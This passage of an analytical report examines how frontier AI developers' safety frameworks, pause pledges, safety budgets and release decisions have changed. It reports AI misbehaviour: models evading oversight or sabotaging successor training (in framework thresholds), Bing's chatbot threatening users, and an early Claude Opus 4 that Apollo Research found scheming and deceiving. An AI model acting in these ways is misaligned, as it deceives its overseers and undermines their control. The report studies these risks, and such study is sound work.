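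Anthropic's promise was the strongest, and it did not depend on what rivals did. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

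OpenAI (2023) called its Preparedness Framework a "living document". The framework rated each model's risk after safeguards, from low to critical. OpenAI would not release a model rated above "medium" (Fortune, 2025) or continue developing one that stayed at "critical". Google DeepMind's policy was more flexible. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company could pause development or deployment, or respond with additional protocols, such as more precise tests.

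Companies had meanwhile made promises to governments too. The voluntary commitments they made to the White House in July 2023 covered testing, security and disclosure, but included no promise to pause development. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

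### Loss of control, and who decides

All three frameworks now address not only misuse by people but also danger from the models themselves, although the early versions gave that danger less attention. A framework that dealt only with misuse would have no bearing on Cotra's second assumption.

Google DeepMind's first version covered autonomy alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and machine-learning research, according to the summary in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents. Version 2.0, from February 2025, added deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, according to AGORA's summary. The current text has a threshold for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it if it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot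 rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then periodically assesses the risk, including from internal use of the model, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning if it finds the risk unacceptable. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team welcomed the new threshold but called its definition vague because Google does not specify which tests would show that a model had reached it.

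OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The new version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A critic who compared the two versions in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new one for prominently including misalignment during internal deployment, which the old one had covered in a single frustrating sentence. But the critic found the proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. OpenAI also generally did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and the critic concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

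Anthropic's policy originally had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 the company downgraded it to a checkpoint, which prompts more testing but no automatic safeguards, and added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research. If a model crossed a later version of the research threshold, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. The company still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

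Anthropic's current policy has a separate threshold for misaligned systems, which a company reaches when it relies heavily on AI systems that could plausibly carry out sabotage, for instance by manipulating how their successors are trained, and so permanently raise the odds of a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to describe the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage, and it expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it. Its commitment here is mainly to disclosure, whereas for the chemical and biological threshold it lists specific protections that it will maintain or improve.

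At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on a release and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The board and the trust must also approve the release if the case for it rests largely on rivals' models making the added risk small. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function", and the GovAI reviewer pointed out that a reader cannot tell who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. None of the three frameworks gives a regulator or outside evaluator a veto.

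### How the promises changed

The table sets four changes beside one another. They don't all go in the same direction.

| Developer and date | Earlier text | Later text | Reason or aim the developer gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model above "medium" risk | "High" models need sufficient safeguards before release; "critical" ones also need them during development; OpenAI may adjust its requirements after a rival's release | Safety will depend more and more on having real safeguards in place |
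| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop any sophisticated insider or any state-compromised insider | Misuse is likelier to come through a jailbreak than a theft, and few employees could steal a model |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards are not ready, whatever rivals do | A duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | If careful companies stop, the least careful ones set the pace |
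| Google, April 2026 | Basic security recommended for models with dangerous misuse capabilities | Added measures against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government | Those actors pose risks that the basic level does not address |

OpenAI's change replaced a limit on risk ratings with a judgment about safeguards. All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition* quotes the company's explanation that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The new rule isn't necessarily laxer, because the old rating also took safeguards into account. It applied to a real model in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, the highest level, in the unreleased model Astra. Under the framework, a model at that level needs safeguards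 while OpenAI is still developing it.

The same revision removed persuasion from the tracked risks. OpenAI said it would handle political manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion call for a response from society, but did not think this excused the company. The first version's "critical" level had described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests. That ability would help a model trying to take control.

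Anthropic changed its security requirement on May 14, 2025, shortly before it released its first model under ASL-3. The timing raises the suspicion that the company lowered its standard because it could not meet it. Its stated reasoning is not absurd, though. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon is more likely to trick the public product than to recruit an Anthropic engineer. For the threshold on automated research, the company argued that the danger was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally did not depend on theft. But like a sophisticated insider, an AI system working inside the company knows the internal systems and has legitimate access to some of them. Defenses against sophisticated insiders might therefore also have helped against such a system. Google strengthened its defenses against insiders a year later.

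Anthropic had already dropped a smaller promise in March 2025, which was to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It called this arrangement needlessly complex, because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it moved up to stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), completely rewritten for version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding safeguards are in the industry list, and the company wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It added Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it described as "not hard commitments". In April, it clarified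 in the policy that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

### What a careless competitor can switch off

All three companies now let the behavior of rivals affect what they require of themselves, though to different degrees.

Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical" model if a rival had already released a similar one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the change, applies the clause to cases where a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To use the clause, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

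Google considers competitors' models when it judges how much risk its own release would add. When it assesses misuse, it may consider whether another company has released an equally capable model with weaker protections, in which case Google's release is less likely to make much difference. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if comparable public models have weaker security.

This reasoning works reasonably well for misuse, because a terrorist who can already get instructions from one model gains little from a second. It works badly for takeover, because each model that might seize control adds to the risk. If two models each have an independent 5% chance of doing so, the combined risk is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8%, nearly twice the risk from one. Google's framework partly reflects this difference. Its list of factors for judging deployment safeguards against misalignment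 doesn't include other companies' models, although a comparison with them can still justify a lower level of security.

Anthropic's clauses are the most explicit. They require a delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A third clause requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to copy a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay.

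Suppose that Anthropic, a careful rival and a careless rival are all about to build highly capable models. Anthropic has no clear lead, so it has no duty to delay on that ground. Not all its competitors are careful, so it has no duty to match their precautions before going ahead. A single careless company near the front is enough to remove both duties, however careful the other rival is. This is close to how Cotra thought racing could make her naive-safety-effort assumption "effectively accurate". Anthropic could still choose to stop, and it wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover.

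### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its test results were too ambiguous to support a strong public case for joint action. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. A single company might be unable to provide some safeguards for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have written easy requirements for its higher levels and then met them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

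The competitive argument got more attention. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected heightened competition and a lack of effective regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader case in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that it can be done safely. He added that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

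In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some now regard such promises from any laboratory as worthless and expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business. Mowshowitz also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Anthropic had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top". Within months of its publication, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and other developers could also copy a retreat.

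The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, asked seven outside reviewers to assess nine developers, mostly from public documents and a survey. As Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". Several reviewers have long been worried about advanced AI, so their view of how much the changes matter may not be typical, but the changes themselves mostly appear in the companies' own texts.

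Anthropic's argument about rivals is a serious one. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a small lead that insists on total safety loses to a less careful team. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, pausing while others continued without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It also reported that it had met ASL-3 at reasonable cost. It therefore withdrew the promise before keeping it had become very hard. A promise to pause is most useful when competitors are close and the company would rather continue, since a company with a comfortable lead has much less need to bind itself. A less drastic revision might have kept a pause of limited length, or one that lapsed only after a careless rival had overtaken Anthropic.

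In return, outsiders learn more. Anthropic must now acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. If it relies on that comparison, it must explain what it knows about competitors and what it has done to persuade governments to act. The trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report. These rules don't force the company to stop, but they would make it harder to go ahead without explaining why.

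### What the law requires

Legislators have made part of this practice a legal duty. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all call for frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, as Anthropic noted in its February announcement. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Companies can choose to sign the European code as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable by criteria they set themselves. Google's current framework includes such a "risk acceptance determination".

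The legal duties need not cover everything in a company's own policy. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices match the Californian and European rules. It covers loss of control, incident reporting, outside experts and the allocation of responsibility. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework as the foundation, which includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document and still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The GovAI reviewer thought such separation unnecessary and was tentatively glad that Google did not appear to have done the same. Separate documents let a company experiment with ambitious promises without making each one a legal obligation, but the most ambitious promises may then be the easiest to withdraw.

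Amodei has asked for more binding rules. In his November essay, he proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

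### Policies as evidence of conduct

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all described ways their own models might escape human control, so none of them is naive in the sense of never having considered that risk. A written policy is good evidence of what a company has thought about, but much weaker evidence of what it will do when its promises become hard to keep, partly because each company writes, interprets and revises its own rules.

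Anthropic's first review of its own compliance, in October 2024, reported four lapses. The company had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed some test tasks without updating the policy. Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and in one domain the tests were not explicitly designed to provide the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It began to track the missing techniques, and in the other three cases it changed or clarified the rule. For instance, it extended the testing interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. The explanation is reasonable, and reporting a three-day delay suggests that someone took the policy seriously. But a company that writes its own policy can also return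 to compliance by changing a rule it has missed.

Written goals seem to influence work inside Anthropic. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it finished one goal about three months early. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that would match or exceed everything found by participants in its reward program. The Future of Life Institute judged the industry more harshly. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) summarizes the findings of an earlier panel, which blamed the shortfall mainly on the uneven depth, specificity and quality of what companies had put into practice.

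A larger test began in November 2026, when Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years of ordinary progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the effective scale of training grows by a factor of 9, and at double the rate of progress it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

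Anthropic revised this threshold twice between February and July. The July revision made it harder to cross, because a steady or slowing rate of progress no longer counted, even if AI tools were making that rate far higher than it would otherwise have been. Four months later, the company nevertheless declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. METR, which had reviewed an unredacted risk report from August, calculated that the report's figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers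 at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic would have had to pause if the safeguards for the next level were not ready. Under the current policy, it plans to log and analyze all critical AI development, do ambitious security research, systematically assess its models' alignment, and publish the findings subject to outside review. It is required to delay only if one of the competitor clauses applies. When it disclosed the decision in an amendment to its prospectus for investors, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

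Despite the missing duty, Amodei announced a delay to the company's next training run later that month. Outsiders have little basis for judging the threshold decision itself. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers.

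## Money, computing power and staff given to safety

A company can publish a strict safety policy and still give the people who carry it out few resources. Its budget is stronger evidence of its priorities, because chips used by a safety team cannot also train the next product. Outsiders know a good deal about how much the leading developers spend, but little about how they divide that spending.

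### Two ways of counting

Firms rarely publish their safety budgets, and lately they have disclosed less about their models in general. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with computing resources among the major gaps.

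A company that wanted to publish a figure for safety would first have to decide what to include. Human raters teach a model to do what users ask, which customers pay for, and to refuse dangerous requests, which is a safety measure. The same staff and training run can produce both. Decker holds that alignment research is capabilities research, and on that view the company could count the whole cost as either one.

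Resources given to safety can be counted narrowly or broadly. The narrow count covers only work aimed at preventing AI takeover, such as searching a model for hidden goals or testing whether it would sabotage its developers. The broad count covers all safety work, including protection against misuse, bias and false statements. Both leave out ordinary training to follow instructions, because a company needs that to have a product at all.

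Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 4 work on takeover risk, 8 on other safety problems and 20 on instruction training. Its safety share is 4% on a narrow count, which includes only takeover work, and 12% on a broad count, which includes the other safety problems too. The company could claim 32% by also counting instruction training. Only the narrow count bears directly on Cotra's naive-safety-effort assumption.

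### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI founded a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over the four years. This was in addition to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of ChatGPT.

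The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work on alignment, so the plan depended on having the chips. This resembles one of Cotra's non-baseline ideas, getting help from models too weak to take control. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

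OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power to the safety team was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only what the company had secured by July 2023, not what it would acquire later. A source quoted by Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said OpenAI never told the team how it would spread the amount over the four years, and listed three possible readings.

The table shows the share of OpenAI's total supply that each reading would have implied. It assumes that supply equaled the secured amount in the first year and then tripled every year. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI's spending on computing power has grown at about that rate.

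| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of the 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

If "secured" also covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the base was larger and the pledge was worth more.

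Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said the team never got close to the promised 20%. OpenAI gave it far less in quarterly reviews of computing budgets, and between reviews senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The news site OODA Loop carried a similar account from a team member, who said OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised amount.

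Five of Kahn's sources said the team's chip shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned after the staff rebelled, but Sutskever never went back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win chips for it. One source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. On either account, a public promise had less effect on the team's budget than the standing of the team's leader inside the company.

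Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024. Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left, and folded its work into broader research. Explaining his resignation publicly, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Palazzolo, in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, adds that Leike thought the team had too little say over the company's work. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time before they reached a "breaking point".

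Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him but described a different approach, with rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and much more emphasis on models already in development than on theories about future ones. Cotra's Magma works roughly this way.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike complained of the same shortage under his own name, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Still, the reports don't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. It had pledged the computing power to a problem, not to one team, and it expected "many teams" to contribute. Under the third reading in the table, it had to provide only 1% in the first year. The promise was too vague for anyone outside the company to tell when OpenAI had broken it.

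Magma, the hypothetical AI company in Cotra's 2022 paper, would never have founded a team like OpenAI's Superalignment team, so for a while OpenAI was doing more than Cotra assumed. But OpenAI disbanded the team after less than eleven months, with the problem it was meant to solve still unsolved.

### Staff and research papers

By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person) had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). People who leave one company may continue similar work at another, as Leike soon did at Anthropic.

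These figures are more than two years old, and developers rarely publish newer ones. Job titles are an unreliable substitute, because an engineer who monitors the company's own models for sabotage may work in the security department, and a "safety" team may spend most of its time on everyday misuse.

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the AI safety field at about 1,100 full-time workers, including about 600 in technical research, compared with a total of about 400 in 2022. McAleese counted people whose main job is AI safety, mostly at organizations concerned with catastrophic risk, so his figure is closer to the narrow count than the broad one. Adding academics and engineers who do some safety work would raise it considerably. His totals imply growth of about 40% a year, while Josh You estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power has quadrupled every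 year.

Safety papers are easier to count than safety staff. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams found 80 papers on safe AI development published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or between two and three a month for the three companies combined. The total includes work on preventing large-scale misuse as well as accidents, so it belongs to the broad count.

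Turning that into a share would require the companies' total published output, and the result would probably overstate how much of their research is on safety. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capability research secret and fewer reasons to hide their safety research.

### Anthropic's accounts and one ratio

Anthropic has disclosed the most useful figures, partly because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's November filing that it had operating expenses of $17.5 billion and revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Computing power and infrastructure made up nearly $10 billion of its spending that quarter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the figure for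 the whole first half of the year as $8.945 billion. In all of 2023 it was $433 million.

Neither Nolan nor Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a separate figure for safety, and American accounting rules don't require a company to divide its research spending by purpose. The closest figure is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimated that safety took about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI systems took about 12%.

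The 6% belongs to the broad count. It is also a share of research computing only, and Anthropic uses much of its computing power to serve customers. To compare safety with total outlays, let s be the safety share of research computing, r the share of all computing that goes to research, and C the total bill:

safety computing = s × r × C

With s = 6%, r = 50% and C = $10 billion, Anthropic spent about $300 million on computing for safety in the third quarter. That is 3% of its computing bill and 1.7% of its operating expenses.

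Both shares are uncertain. One week in July may not represent the quarter, so s could plausibly lie between 4% and 9%, and 50% for r is a guess that could be off by 20 points either way. That puts the estimate between $120 million (0.04 × 0.3 × $10 billion) and $630 million (0.09 × 0.7 × $10 billion), or 1.2% to 6.3% of the computing bill. Safety salaries would be additional. The narrow figure for computing can't be higher than the broad one, but it could be far lower.

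Anthropic recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges that quarter for a program that matches its employees' donations to charity, more than three times the top of the range. Some of that money may support safety research outside the company, which no count of Anthropic's own safety work would include.

The same calculation isn't possible for OpenAI without a comparable figure for its safety share. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that put OpenAI's 2025 costs at $34 billion and its revenue at $13.07 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power.

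The totals are better evidence about racing forward. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and $70 billion of that is due within 12 months. At the third-quarter rate, a full year's revenue would be $68 billion, so the company needs to keep selling to meet its commitments. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's original October filing as putting AI that improves AI at the center of the business plan and warning that rivals will win if Anthropic doesn't achieve it. This is very close to the effort Cotra attributed to Magma. But Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover the first year's commitments twice, so it could afford a pause of a few months, though the pause would be expensive.

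The law also leaves Anthropic room to spend on safety. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company tells investors that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing.

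### How much a small share matters

Giving safety a small share of resources is weak evidence of carelessness, because some precautions need little money. Shlegeris thought the ten employees in his scenario could achieve a lot with perhaps 3% of their company's computing power. The middle estimate for Anthropic is also 3%, although all of Shlegeris's 3% would go to preventing AI takeover. Some research depends more on a few good people than on computing power. And the most expensive precaution, holding back a profitable model, appears in the accounts as lost revenue, not as safety spending.

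The Superalignment team's plan required a great deal of computing power to build and test an automated researcher. A developer that gives such a plan only a small allocation of chips is deciding not to carry it out. Anthropic could pay for more safety research, but chips are scarce enough that it paid a premium for short-term supplies in the third quarter.

Computing power for safety can also grow fast while its share stays constant. If Anthropic's research computing quadruples in a year and safety keeps 6% of it, safety will get four times as much as before, equal to 24% of this year's research total. That growth would be reassuring if making AI safe took a fixed amount of work, but if each stronger model brings new problems, safety research may only be keeping pace, or falling behind.

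A company can raise safety's share of its research computing without slowing capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Suppose the developer has 100 units and gives 47 to capability, 3 to safety and 50 to customers, so safety gets 6% of research computing. If it moves 3 units from customers to safety, the safety share rises to about 11%, but capability research does not slow. If it takes the 3 units from capability research instead, the share rises to 12% and capability research slows. An outsider who saw only the safety share could hardly tell the two cases apart.

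In Gan's model, safety research that takes computing power from customers, and takes more of it early on, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. Among the rules Gan tested, also cutting capability research improves these results by no more than one percentage point. Gan assumes the starting probabilities and the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, but the model shows that a company could in principle race forward and still make much more than a naive safety effort. Early work matters in the model because the safety knowledge is needed before dangerous AI systems are built. A pledge that left most of its computing power to the fourth year, as OpenAI's may have done, would lose much of that benefit.

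Gan also notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research. A minimum would be easier to enforce than a promise like OpenAI's, but only if the rule defined the total from which the share is calculated and the work that counts as safety research. Someone outside the company would also have to check the figures. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor measurements like these. It says it would expect its own numbers to change if developers agreed to coordinate their pace.

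## Decisions to release a model or hold it back

A developer that holds back a finished model gives up revenue and lets its rivals catch up, so release decisions are a good test of what a company will sacrifice for safety. The reason for holding back also matters. The developer may fear that customers will find the model unreliable or offensive, that criminals will use it, or that the model will act against its developers. Cotra's naive-safety-effort assumption allows for hard work on product quality and misuse, so holding a model back counts directly against the assumption only when the developer fears what the model itself might do.

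A delayed release is weak evidence against racing forward, because a company can withhold a model from the public while its own researchers use it to build a stronger one.

### GPT-4 and the partner that didn't wait

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. Between those dates, it spent more than six months testing the model and training it to be safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts. Most of this work concerned everyday problems and misuse, such as false statements and advice on making weapons. OpenAI also let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources on their own. The early versions were not effective at this. The center never tested the final version, which was more capable in some relevant ways. Still, unlike Cotra's Magma, OpenAI arranged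 a test for something close to takeover before any law or written policy required one.

The public had already used a version of the model by then. On February 7, 2023, OpenAI's partner Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and later confirmed that the chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4. Within ten days the chatbot had threatened users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had earlier tested the chatbot in India, where a user complained to the company in November 2022 that it was misbehaving. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tried an early version of GPT-4 there without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI.

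Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, then began to relax the limit within days. The launch embarrassed the company but did it little other harm. Microsoft's motive was commercial, since its chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented the new Bing as a challenge to Google. The fault was one of product quality, because the chatbot could not carry out its threats. Still, OpenAI's months of testing did not determine when people first used GPT-4, because Microsoft also had the model and was less patient. This was a small example of Cotra's worry about the least cautious developer.

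### Shorter tests and late documents

OpenAI gave its next major models much less time. It launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the date, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams.

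In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its newest models, down from months. The company answered that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That explanation is reasonable for problems testers already know to look for, but less convincing for problems nobody has thought of yet. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work.

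Some developers released models before documenting them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published a short model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google called the release experimental and said it had tested the model. The delay doesn't prove otherwise, but outsiders had only the company's word until the card came out.

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, one day after an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on the social network X. The company did not publish a model card until six weeks later. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities before the launch. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for not showing the results.

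In all these cases, the companies apparently wanted to get a product out quickly. The tests they shortened or failed to document covered weapons and hacking, and in some cases a model's ability to act on its own, so less time for testing also meant less time to look for signs of takeover risk. None of the releases led to a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence that the testing was adequate, because models incapable of great harm would have been safe to release after a week of testing or none.

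### Claude Opus 4 and an outside warning

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4, as a precaution against misuse, and still released the model to the public on May 22, 2025. The screening classifiers took work to build and sometimes block harmless questions.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of the model and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. It had invited outsiders to look for the kind of behavior that Cotra feared, and it changed the model because of what they found, but the remedy was close to Magma's routine of retraining and retesting.

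### Claude Mythos and the public

In early 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic explained in the system card that these skills would help both defenders and attackers, so it would give the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially kept from the public entirely. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 out of general caution, because it didn't know what people would do with fluent machine-written text, and GPT-2 proved harmless. Mythos posed a more specific danger. If it had been released, Mowshowitz wrote, anyone with a credit card could have obtained ways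 to break into nearly all the world's software.

The table follows access to Mythos Preview and the models that succeeded it.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access | Time since employees first had it |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's employees gained access to an early version | None |
| Early April | About 50 organizations gained access, to look for flaws in important software | 6 weeks |
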